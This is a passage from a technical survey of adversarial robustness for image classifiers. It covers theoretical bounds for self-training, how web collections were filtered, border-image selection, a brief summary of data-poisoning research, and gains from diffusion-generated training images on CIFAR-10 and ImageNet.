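*The worked example again, from the bound in Carmon and colleagues.*

If half of the collection is irrelevant, it must therefore be four times as large, with twice as many relevant inputs. A perfect filter would bring the requirement back to 18 million relevant inputs, so removing irrelevant data helps a lot in this model. Carmon and colleagues also proved that, for some choices of μ, self-training fails if the total is below a smaller constant times the same 1/α² formula. This limit applies to their version of self-training, and another method might need fewer inputs. Experiments are needed to measure how much irrelevant pictures hurt a neural network.

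Unlabelled data can also come from a different source than the labelled data but contain similar classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) studies a version of the model in which the unlabelled inputs have their own two class means, unequal class sizes and noise that need not be Gaussian. Its theorem on robust accuracy still assumes that the two means are separated by a multiple of √d and that neither class is too rare.

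The error formula gives a rough idea of how much the source of unlabelled data can differ from the original task. Suppose the unlabelled clouds are centred on ν and −ν instead of μ and −μ, and most pseudo-labels are correct. With unlimited data, self-training learns the direction of ν. The resulting classifier is robust on the original task if the cosine between ν and μ is well above ε. With ε = 0.25, the two directions can differ by up to about 75 degrees. Beyond that, extra data from the source may never make the classifier robust.

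### Bounds that don't assume Gaussian clouds

Zhai and colleagues also proved a bound for two-class problems with any distribution of data. It starts from the split of the error under attack into a natural part and a label-free stability part. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f in a given family satisfies

$$\text{robust error} \le \Pr[\exists x' : f(x') \neq f(x)] + \hat R(f) + \text{Rad} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

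Here $\hat R(f)$ is the error on n unaltered labelled examples, and Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random labels. The last three terms are a standard bound for ordinary learning, so only clean accuracy requires labels. With δ = 0.05, the final term is 6.4 percentage points for 4,000 labels and 1.8 points for 50,000.

The bound doesn't give the number of unlabelled images needed. Its first term is the true probability of instability over all possible inputs, and the theorem doesn't cover the error from estimating it on a finite sample. Large neural networks can also fit random labels almost perfectly, which makes Rad so large that the bound no longer rules anything out.

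The split itself holds up well in their CIFAR-10 experiment. They kept 10,000 labels and used the other 40,000 training images without labels.

| | 10,000 labels only | With 40,000 unlabelled | With all 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73.8% | 73.4% | 85.4% |
| Robust accuracy | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Correct answers that survive the attack | 50.8% | 57.9% | 58.5% |

*CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under seven-step PGD, from Zhai and colleagues.*

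Without labels, the images gave only 40% of the gain in robust accuracy that they gave with labels. But they gave 92% of the gain in stability (last row) and none of the gain in clean accuracy. The loss on the unlabelled images used the model's own current predictions as targets, as the adapted VAT did.

Najafi and colleagues gave a bound for a different attacker, who can change some inputs a lot as long as the average size of the changes stays within a limit. For each unlabelled input, their learner calculates the loss under attack for every possible label and combines these losses according to a setting λ. If the losses are 0.4 for cat, 1.4 for dog and 2.4 for frog, the most optimistic setting gives 0.4, the most pessimistic gives 2.4, and a neutral setting gives the average, 1.4.

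The bound holds only if the labelled share of the data is above a threshold called the minimum supervision ratio. The threshold is low when the inputs are highly informative about their labels and the model family can represent that relationship. Otherwise, the learner has to be more pessimistic. Complete pessimism lowers the threshold to zero, but raises the training loss and so weakens the guarantee. The ratio depends on the true distribution of the data, so in practice nobody can know it before collecting labels.

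Missing labels are expensive in this bound even when the condition holds. For K classes and a labelled share η, their limit on the complexity term is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\eta} + K\sqrt{1-\eta}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With ten classes and a tenth of the examples labelled, this is 9.8 times its value for fully labelled data. Reducing it to that value would take 96 times as many examples. The experiments with pseudo-labels showed a far smaller penalty, so the bound is probably very pessimistic for image datasets.

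### Labels needed in the worst case

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, ask how many labels are enough for every possible distribution. They allow any set of perturbations but consider only two classes. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means that the error is below a chosen level r with high probability.

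In ordinary PAC learning, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible combination. Attias and colleagues use a stricter count, $\mathrm{VC}_U$, in which a classifier must also give the same answer throughout each input's neighbourhood. $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is never larger than the VC dimension and can be far smaller. If some classifier in the family has zero robust error, the number of labels needed is about $\mathrm{VC}_U / r$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of unlabelled inputs needed is about the same as the number of labelled examples a fully supervised robust method would need.

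A small example shows how the two numbers can differ. Suppose inputs come in 1,000 pairs, A and B, whose neighbourhoods share a single point. Every classifier in the family labels A positive and B negative, and the classifiers differ only in how they label the shared points. If only one member of each pair occurs, a robust classifier from this family has to give the shared point that member's label. Finding out which members occur takes on the order of 1,000 inputs, but their labels add no information, because A is always positive and B is always negative. $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is zero here, although a supervised method would still use a label for every input.

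Their algorithm resembles robust self-training:

1. For every classifier in the family, count any input where its answer changes within the neighbourhood as a mistake. Then use the labelled examples to learn a classifier with low error on unaltered inputs.
2. Pseudo-label the unlabelled inputs with it.
3. Run a supervised robust learning method on the result.

As in robust self-training, the first classifier doesn't have to be robust. The first step saves labels by ruling out classifiers that could never be robust. Training an ordinary classifier instead would take about as many labels as the VC dimension, which is still an exponential improvement on the earlier guarantees.

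The guarantee is much weaker when no classifier in the family is perfectly robust, as is the case on CIFAR-10 so far. If the best one has a robust error of η, the algorithm guarantees only an error of at most 3η + r. For η = 20%, that bound is more than 60%, which is worse than always giving the same answer when there are two equally common classes. In the worst case, getting down to η + r takes as many labels as supervised learning, even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly. Attias and colleagues left open how low the error can go with the smaller number of labels.

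### Which assumptions fail for real images

The Gaussian formulas don't apply to CIFAR-10. They assume that $\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is much larger than 1/ε². For ε = 0.25, this means that d must be much more than 256 times $n_0$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so ordinary learning would have to succeed with far fewer than 12 examples. If $n_0$ is a more realistic 4,000, the formula for robust learning gives 876 labels, which is fewer than the 4,000 that ordinary learning needs.

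The model also leaves out the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. On real images, making a classifier robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. In the model, the direction with the lowest clean error, μ, is also extremely robust, and any direction close enough to μ does well on both measures.

Labelling mistakes also do more harm outside the Gaussian model. Within it, they affect the noise in only one direction, and the noise in the other directions averages out. An image classifier's mistakes follow a pattern, so adding more unlabelled images repeats them instead of cancelling them out.

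How much more data robust learning needs than ordinary learning depends on how the data is distributed. Schmidt and colleagues built a second model in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, so a classifier that rounds first can learn to be robust from a single labelled example. When they added a similar step to networks for the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits, robust training took far fewer examples. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values vary continuously.

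## Finding, filtering and trimming real unlabelled data

The theorems assume a supply of relevant unlabelled inputs, which in practice someone has to find. In 2019 Carmon's group and Uesato's group both used 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Its images were already the right size and came from the same searches, but most of them show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

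### Two ways to filter the same collection

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier can't sort the images alone, because it has no way to answer "none of these". It puts a picture of a teapot into one of the ten animal and vehicle classes, sometimes with high confidence. Carmon and colleagues got around this by training a classifier with an eleventh class:

1. Draw a million images at random from those whose search words never occur in CIFAR-10, and label them all "not CIFAR-10".
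2. Train a wide residual network on these and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers of both in each batch and a weight of only 0.1 on the eleventh class.
3. Discard every image in the collection that closely resembles a CIFAR-10 test image.
4. For each of the ten classes, keep the 50,000 remaining images that the network assigns to it most confidently.

The eleventh class required no human labelling, though the other ten used all of CIFAR-10's labels. The network distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other images with 93.8% accuracy. At that error rate, it would wrongly accept about four million of the 66 million candidates, so there is good reason to keep only the most confident choices.

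Uesato and colleagues relied on the search words instead. They kept images found with the name of a class or a more specific word, such as a breed of dog. This left about two million images, of which a million were supposed to be dogs and only 50,000 deer or frogs. They then scored each image with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and dropped it if the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 or less to the class its search word implied. They used the top 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 images per class to make sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000.

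Both groups found too few images of some animals. Many of the images classed as frogs or deer in Carmon's set show other things, and the group estimates that 90–95% of the whole set is relevant. Uesato's group filled the gaps in its largest set by repeating images, so that set contains fewer than 500,000 different images.

A model can memorise near-copies of test images in training and then score well on the test without having learned anything general. Carmon's group discarded any image whose colour values differed from a test image's by less than about 36 levels on average (root mean square). That rule removed 13.5 million images, or 17% of the collection, so it probably removed many harmless ones too. Uesato's group compared compact summaries of each image's layout and removed about a million images. In the first version of their paper, they removed only exact copies, and robust accuracies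 were 0.5 to 2 points higher.

### Why the collection is no longer available

MIT took 80 Million Tiny Images offline in 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that its labels included racist and misogynist slurs. The makers had copied their search words automatically from a dictionary database, and nobody had checked the words or the pictures, which made the images easier to collect but let the offensive content in. The makers decided not to clean up the collection because people can't reliably recognise offensive content in millions of pictures this small, and they asked other researchers to stop using it.

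In 2025, Ghosh and colleagues still trained on the 500,000 images that Carmon's group selected. Researchers trying to set new records on CIFAR-10 have mostly switched to generated images. According to Ghosh's group, the best method on the RobustBench leaderboard uses a few hundred million of them.

### Why 500,000 images helped one group and hurt the other

With 500,000 extra images, Carmon's group beat TRADES by 7.1 points. Uesato's group did worse than TRADES with the same number.

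| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 52.58% | 61.9% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 52.64% | 61.2% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 53.35% | 62.1% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 48.99% | 62.5% |

*CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with UAT++ and a 34-layer network in the last three rows, under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. Accuracies from Uesato and colleagues; the last column is calculated from them.*

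The last column hardly changes. The model trained on 500,000 images was as stable as the others, but it misclassified 22 of every 100 unaltered images instead of 14.

The contrast remains under AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attacks Carmon's group used. Ghosh and colleagues report 58.6% robust accuracy for robust self-training with the 500,000 images and 49.2% for TRADES without them. The TRADES figure looks low, because the published TRADES model has the same clean accuracy and scored 52.6% under the strong attack in the table. The true gain is probably closer to 6 points than to 9, but still clear.

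Uesato and colleagues blame the images, since their largest set contains many more that don't belong to the ten classes. That would fit a drop only in clean accuracy. But Carmon's set also contained images mistaken for frogs and deer, and in that group's tests even completely irrelevant images did not harm adversarial training. Bad filtering alone therefore doesn't convincingly explain a result below TRADES.

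The two networks were similar in size, though Uesato's was deeper and narrower, with about a fifth fewer weights. Uesato's network seemed too small for the larger sets, since increasing its depth from 34 to 70 layers added 1.7 points of robust accuracy with 200,000 extra images. A deeper network might also have improved the results with 500,000 images, but Uesato's group reports no such run.

Too little training is an unlikely cause. Carmon's network made only about ten passes through its web images. Uesato's group used 4,096 web images per update for at least 22,000 updates, for a total of at least 90 million images, or about 180 passes. Both groups gave the labelled and the web images equal weight overall, so the balance between them isn't the cause either.

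The most likely cause is a combination of lower-quality images and a network with no spare capacity, but the evidence is inconclusive. Neither group reports training on the other's images, which would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the method.

### What a different source costs

Uesato and colleagues measured the effect of the source more directly in their experiment with 4,000 labels. They replaced the 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with 32,000 from their filtered web set and changed nothing else.

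| Unlabelled images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| 32,000 from the web | 48.6% |
| 32,000 from CIFAR-10 | 54.1% |

*CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under a 20-step attack, with 4,000 labels.*

The web images gave about three quarters of the gain. The remaining 5.5 points are roughly the benefit of having people select the images, as they did for CIFAR-10, even when the learner never sees the labels. The result slightly overstates how well web images work, because the classifier that filtered them was trained on all of CIFAR-10's labels instead of 4,000.

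In their large experiments, they made two changes to limit the damage. They gave each web image less weight, and they passed labelled and web images through the network separately. Separating them matters because the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals using averages over the current batch, so unusual images also affect how the ordinary ones are rescaled. The separation helped slightly. They suspect that wrong pseudo-labels do little harm and that the difference between the labelled and web images causes most of the damage.

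### Relevance and quantity

In the Gaussian model, the amount of data needed grows with 1/α², where α is the share of inputs that are relevant. Carmon and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant inputs on real images by mixing their filtered set with random pictures from the collection, which rarely show any of the ten classes. Every mixture contained 500,000 images. They used a smaller network for these tests, which reached 52.1% robust accuracy when trained without extra data.

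Robust accuracy rose almost steadily with the share of relevant images in the unlabelled data. At 80% it was close to the result for the full filtered set, and at 50% the gain was still noticeable. With only random images, adversarial training gained almost nothing but did not fall below the baseline. A related method, which trains on random noise instead of attacks so that robustness can be proved afterwards, was more sensitive to irrelevant images and fell below its baseline when the relevant share was 20% or zero.

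The extra images don't need correct labels, but the result for random pictures shows that they do need to resemble the images the model will be used on. Training a network to be stable on half a million arbitrary pictures barely made it more stable on pictures of cats and trucks.

To measure the effect of quantity, Carmon's group trained their large network on random subsets of the 500,000 images. About 100,000 images gave half of the full gain. With 40,000, the model did worse than the TRADES baseline, probably because the training settings, which they had not tuned for each size, didn't suit so small a set. They warn against extrapolating from these runs. Under their computing budget, the benefit seemed to level off at around 500,000 images.

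Larger sets could not be tested properly because the collection contained few other relevant images. Adding more images would also have lowered the set's quality, so a plateau could have come from either the larger size or the lower quality.

### Choosing the images near a border

If the first 100,000 images give half the gain, a better choice of 100,000 might give most of it. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the most useful images are those near a border between classes, where a small change is most likely to flip the prediction. Attacking every image to find out which ones flip would take too much computation. Their best method, latent clustering selection with k-means, uses distances inside an ordinary classifier instead:

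1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use it to pseudo-label the rest.
2. Run each unlabelled image through this classifier and record the output of its second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has detected.
3. Group these lists with k-means, which places a fixed number of centres so that the total squared distance from each list to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
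4. For each image, subtract the distance to the nearest centre from the distance to the second nearest.
5. Fill part of the quota with the images for which this difference is smallest, and the rest with a random draw from the remaining images.
6. Train the robust model on the labelled images and the chosen ones.

An image at distances of 5.0 and 5.2 from its two nearest centres has a difference of 0.2 and is likely to be chosen. One at 2.0 and 9.0 has a difference of 7.0 and can be chosen only in the random draw. Some images are drawn at random because a model trained only on border cases overfits to them. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a 20% quota of generated images, the best mix was 40% border images and 60% random ones. On SVHN with a 10% quota of real images, it was 60% border and 40% random.

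Two other selection rules beat a random choice on average but did worse than k-means. The simpler one takes the images about which the classifier is least confident, but networks are often confident for bad reasons, and the rule tends to pick up noisy outliers. The more flexible one replaces the cluster centres with overlapping Gaussian distributions.

| Share of the extra images | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, chosen | SVHN, random | SVHN, chosen |
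|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.8% | 52.9% | 70.3% | 72.9% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 55.3% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| 100% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 75.3% | 75.3% |

*Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, from Ghosh and colleagues. "Chosen" means selection with k-means.*

On SVHN, training with a selected 10% of the unlabelled data works as well as training with all of it. On CIFAR-10, using a selected 10% lowers the result by about 3 points, and using a selected 20% still lowers it by almost 1 point. CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles vary more than SVHN's digits, so a small sample probably misses more of that variety.

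Most of the time saved came from stopping training early rather than from selecting images. With the chosen 20% of the real CIFAR-10 images, training reached its best score after 100 epochs and took 14.8 hours, compared with 28.5 hours for 200 epochs on the full set. But when Ghosh's group stopped training on the full set after 100 epochs, the model had already reached 57.6%, only 0.2 points less than with the chosen 20%. (An epoch here means 50,000 images whatever the size of the set, so both 100-epoch runs did the same amount of work.) Selection does make a fifth of the images nearly as useful as all of them, which helps when storage or memory is short. With generated images, the method had a somewhat larger lead at equal training time, and a variant that generates border images directly avoids producing the full set first.

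### A test on chest X-rays

Ghosh and colleagues also tried their method on medical images. Their labelled set had 852 chest X-rays, half of them from patients who had tested positive for COVID-19. They kept a fifth of the set for testing. The extra images came from a different collection of 5,910 X-rays. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.1, about three times the usual one for CIFAR-10.

| Extra X-rays used | Robust accuracy under PGD | Epoch of the best result |
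|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 53% | not given |
| 10%, chosen | 56% | 36 |
| 20%, chosen | 57% | 47 |
| All | 58% | 60 |

The models rank in the expected order, but the test set had only about 170 images, so the 3-point gap between a random 10% and a chosen 10% is about five X-rays. Each score has a sampling error of almost 4 points. Half of the patients were positive, so a model that gave everyone the same diagnosis would score 50% under any attack, and all four models do only slightly better than that. All four also used extra X-rays, so the comparison doesn't show how much the unlabelled images helped.

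### Contaminated collections

Irrelevant images can do far more damage outside adversarial training than Carmon's group saw. In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 unlabelled ones, then added up to 50,000 images from other datasets. They used four methods in which the model updates its own pseudo-labels as it learns.

The worst contaminants were images that resemble the real classes. When half of the unlabelled images came from CIFAR-100, FlexMatch's clean accuracy fell from 79.2% to 64.3%, and that of FixMatch, a simpler method, fell from 71.3% to 62.5%. Images of house numbers lowered FixMatch's accuracy by less than one percentage point but FlexMatch's by almost ten.

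The paper mainly argues that contamination can do harm that clean accuracy doesn't reveal. When house numbers were added to the unlabelled images, FixMatch's predictions on those images became concentrated in far fewer classes, while its accuracy barely changed. But that measurement includes the house numbers, so it may largely reflect the model putting most digits into the same few classes. None of these models was tested against attacks, so the experiments don't show whether contamination also reduces robustness in ways that clean accuracy doesn't reveal.

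Robust self-training is probably less vulnerable because its labelling model learned from 50,000 labels instead of 40 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. Its pseudo-labels are also fixed, so one mistake can't lead to another.

One remedy is to clean the collection before training. *USE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on the labelled data and measures the entropy of its output for each unlabelled example. Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when it gives every class the same probability. With three classes the maximum is 1.10, and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give 0.83. Relevant examples tend to cluster at low entropy. The method sets its cut-off where examples become rarer than they would be if their entropies were spread evenly over the whole range, and it discards every example above it.

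On CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, averaged over contamination levels from zero to 80%, the filter raised the clean accuracy of virtual adversarial training from 61.8% to 71.5% when the contaminants resembled the real classes. FixMatch already ignores uncertain examples, and the filter slightly lowered its accuracy, from 67.8% to 66.9%, when the contaminants were house numbers. With 1,000 labels, the filter improved every method by 0.5 to 2.7 points. These tests also measured only clean accuracy.

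An entropy filter conflicts with latent clustering selection, since the first discards uncertain images and the second favours images between two clusters. Ghosh's group could use such images because their CIFAR-10 images had already passed through Carmon's filter. In a raw web collection, many images between two clusters would belong to no class, so it makes sense to filter first and look for border cases afterwards.

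### Deliberate poisoning

Besides accidental contamination, unlabelled data from the web could contain images planted by an attacker. Nicholas Carlini showed in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) that planted images amounting to 0.1% of the unlabelled data can make a model misclassify a particular test image. The planted images are blends that change gradually from a labelled image of the wrong class to the target image. As the model trains, it extends the wrong label from one blend to the next until it reaches the target. The more accurate semi-supervised methods were more vulnerable. Carlini also proposed a defence that looks for unlabelled examples whose predictions influence one another unusually strongly during training. He attacked ordinary semi-supervised learning, not adversarial training.

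Unlike online targets, fixed pseudo-labels should block this attack, because the labelling model never trains on the planted images. But robust self-training has another weakness, since its labelling model isn't robust. An attacker could alter a photograph of a dog by at most 8 brightness levels so that the labelling model classifies it as a cat. Adversarial training would then teach the new model to answer "cat" for every picture within 8 levels of the altered one, including the original photograph.

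It is unclear how well this would work in practice. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, unlabelled images remained useful even when nearly half of their pseudo-labels were wrong, but no attacker had chosen those errors. Filters based on confidence or entropy would offer little protection, because an attacker can alter an image until the labelling model is very confident in the wrong class. A robust model would be harder to fool and could check the pseudo-labels, but it would also reject many correct ones.

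## Generating the extra data

Since 2021, researchers have increasingly replaced web images with images from a generative model, usually one trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier. This adds no new photographs, yet the best models trained on generated images now score well above those trained on web images.

### How a diffusion model makes images

The main results use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Ghosh and colleagues describe the standard version, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). Training takes a real image $x_0$, draws Gaussian noise η, and mixes the two:

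$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\; \eta$$

The number $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t grows, so early steps give a slightly grainy picture and late steps give almost pure noise. A neural network learns to predict η from $x_t$ and t by minimizing the squared error.

To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts part of it and adds a little fresh noise. It repeats these steps until the image is clean. Each random start leads to a different image.

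Adversarial training then uses both the real and the generated images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used batches of 30% real and 70% generated images when they had a million generated images. An epoch was again 50,000 images, and their robust loss, TRADES, needs a class for every image.

### Where the class labels come from

The diffusion loss doesn't use class labels, so the generator is unconditional and its images have to be labeled afterwards. Wang's group followed the approach used in robust self-training. They used an ordinary classifier with 96.2% clean accuracy to assign pseudo-labels to five million generated images, then kept the 100,000 images in each class that the classifier was most confident about.

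A class-conditional generator also receives the class as an input. During training, this is the true class of each real image. Afterwards, the user chooses the class and can generate, for example, 500,000 images of cats. Each generated image therefore comes with a label, but only because the generator learned from labelled images.

| One million generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
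|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, with pseudo-labels | 89.8% | 62.5% | 10.2 | 27.3 |
| Class-conditional | 91.1% | 63.4% | 8.9 | 27.8 |

*CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Accuracies from Wang and colleagues; errors, in percentage points, calculated from them.*

The class-conditional generator's advantage comes entirely from lower natural error, since its boundary error is slightly higher. Better class information seems to improve classification but barely change stability, as happened when true labels replaced pseudo-labels on SVHN.

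Both rows depend on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, which were used to train either the labelling classifier or the generator. The class-conditional row also used the classifier to pick the best fifth of the images. So these results don't show how well generated images would work with only a few thousand labels.

### From one million images to 300 million

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained models on a million images from an unconditional DDPM. A 70-layer wide residual network reached 64.2% robust accuracy with these images and 66.6% with real images from the web. They also made data augmentation work, where earlier attempts had failed, by combining it with averaging the network's weights over the course of training.

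Later that year, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used 100 million images, again from an unconditional DDPM, and reached 66.1%. That was 9 points above the previous best without outside data and almost level with the result from web images. The best model in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) reached 62.8% with ten million DDPM images.

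Wang's group replaced DDPM with the class-conditional version of EDM, a newer diffusion model that makes an image in about 20 steps. With 50 million generated images, the 70-layer network reached 70.7%, which beat every model then on the leaderboard, including those trained on web images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used the same method in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with 300 million generated images and a 94-layer network, and reached 73.7%.

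That model still led the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 in April 2026. All top ten entries used generated images or built on a model that did, and the best model trained on web images came eleventh. The second-ranked entry added a filtering step to the leader's network. It scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack adapted to it, and RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known score.

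More scaling will probably not bring robust accuracy to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises earlier scaling experiments as showing that it levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

### How much of the gain comes from the images

Huang and colleagues collect results for different amounts of generated data and add their own method, which also uses the diffusion model's internal features.

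| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 50 million, with diffusion features matched | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

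*CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, from Huang and colleagues.*

The last score would have placed third on the April leaderboard. But the rows differ in more than the number of images. The network changes twice (ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of small patches), and the later runs are much longer. Wang's group isolated the effect of the amount of generated data by training one network for 400 epochs and changing only that amount.

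| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | At the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 10 million | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

*WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, from Wang and colleagues.*

The first million images add 9 points and the next 49 million add about 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network is too small to use them all. Another reason is that most of the 50 million never enter training, since 400 epochs at 35,000 generated images per epoch use at most 14 million.

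Longer training improves robust accuracy when the set of generated images is large. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it from 54.6% to 53.1%, even with early stopping. Most of the increase from 63.35% to 67.31% in the first table therefore comes from longer training, which helps only because the generated images prevent overfitting.

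On ImageNet, Huang's group kept the network fixed and added four million generated images.

| Network | No generated images | 4 million | 4 million, with diffusion features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 49.4% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.6% | 54.9% | 55.5% |

*Robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, from Huang and colleagues.*

Both networks started from pretrained weights, and the images still added 4.9 and 3.3 points. Clean accuracy rose as well, by 2.5 and 0.9 points.

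### Matching the diffusion model's features

To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to represent what the picture shows. Huang's group uses these representations as an extra training target, a method they call diffusion representation alignment (DRA). For each training image:

1. Add a little noise to the unattacked image and run it through the frozen diffusion model, together with its class.
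2. Record the activations near the middle of the diffusion model and average them over all positions in the image. The resulting list of numbers is the target.
3. Attack the classifier as usual, and record the classifier's own internal features for the perturbed image.
4. Pass those features through a small extra network that translates them into the diffusion model's format.
5. Measure the cosine similarity between the translated features and the target. This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
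6. Subtract 1.2 times the similarity from the TRADES loss, and update the classifier and the small network.

This resembles distillation from an ordinary teacher, except that the student matches features instead of class scores. The method still uses labels twice, in TRADES and in the class given to the diffusion model.

After training, only the classifier remains, so its predictions take no longer than before. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR and 13% longer on ImageNet.

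DRA helps most when there are no generated images, raising clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. With a million or more generated images, it adds 0.5 to 1.3 points of robust accuracy. The classifier therefore seems to learn from the generated images some of what it would otherwise learn from the features.

Matching other networks' features worked less well than matching the diffusion model's. Huang's group trained a classifier with the diffusion model's architecture on the same kind of noisy images and used its features as the target. Robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% without any matching, so training on noisy images isn't enough to produce useful features. On ImageNet, the group tried features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, three networks pretrained without class labels, and training collapsed within a few epochs every time. The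 group thinks these features change too much when the input does. Diffusion features change less, but a classifier built directly on frozen diffusion features still isn't competitively robust.

### Why images made from the same data help

A generator trained on 50,000 images has no information about cats beyond what those images contain. The classifier is trained on the same images, so it isn't obvious why the generator would help.

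Generated images help partly by reducing robust overfitting. Without them, the network's robust accuracy in Wang's experiment ended up almost 60 percentage points higher on training images than on test images. The network can memorise 50,000 images together with their perturbations, but not a million. With 500,000 generated images or more, robust accuracy no longer fell towards the end of training. Preventing this fall can't explain the whole gain, because early stopping also prevents it, and generated images still raised the best robust accuracy during training from 54.4% to 63.4%.

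The generated images also cover the space of likely pictures more smoothly than the real ones. Adversarial training makes a network stable within a small distance of each training image, but a new test image usually lies much farther away. A generator trained on a brown horse in a field and a white horse on a beach might produce a brown horse on a beach, and training on that image can make the classifier stable around it too. In Wang's experiments, training on a million generated images alone worked better than training on the 50,000 real ones alone. Five stronger kinds of data augmentation gave no further improvement when used with the generated images, perhaps because those images already varied in more useful ways.

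Generated images may also be easier to classify. Huang's group cites earlier work finding that classifiers recognise them more readily than real ones, and Wang's selection by confidence makes the set of one million easier still. Easy images might help a network learn robust features instead of memorising noise in images that are too hard for it. Consistent with this, Huang's group found that a network trained with generated images needed only 11 directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, while a network trained without them needed 14.

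Wang's group concludes nearly the opposite. They infer that some generated images are hard to classify robustly, because accuracy on the training set fell as they added more of them. But a network would also score lower on a larger set because it can't memorise it, so the fall doesn't show that the individual images are harder.

### The dispute over image quality

Wang's group attributes much of its progress to better images. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. DDPM's FID on CIFAR-10 is 3.28, and class-conditional EDM's is 1.82. The group also made sets of a million images each, and varied the quality between sets by changing how the generators removed noise.

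| Images from unconditional generators | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
| EDM, 5 steps | 37.8 | 57.2% |
| Older diffusion model, original sampler | 10.1 | 60.5% |
| Older diffusion model, improved sampler | 3.0 | 61.5% |
| EDM, 20 steps | 2.0 | 62.5% |

*WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, from Wang and colleagues.*

Better images gave better classifiers in every row, but images with an FID of 10.1 gave three quarters of the gain of the best ones. Even the worst set, made in too few steps, was clearly better than no extra images.

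Huang and colleagues doubt that quality matters most, though they did not test this directly. Gowal's group has more direct evidence for the same view. They found that even unrealistic images drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution can improve robustness. This result is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Carmon's group in which half a million irrelevant photographs barely helped, unless the random images kept some resemblance to CIFAR-10.

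The quality and quantity of the generated images probably both matter, with quality mattering more once there are many of them. FID is an imperfect measure of how useful the images are, because it measures how close they are to the training images. A generator that copied the training images exactly would get a perfect score but give the classifier no new information.

### What the images cost

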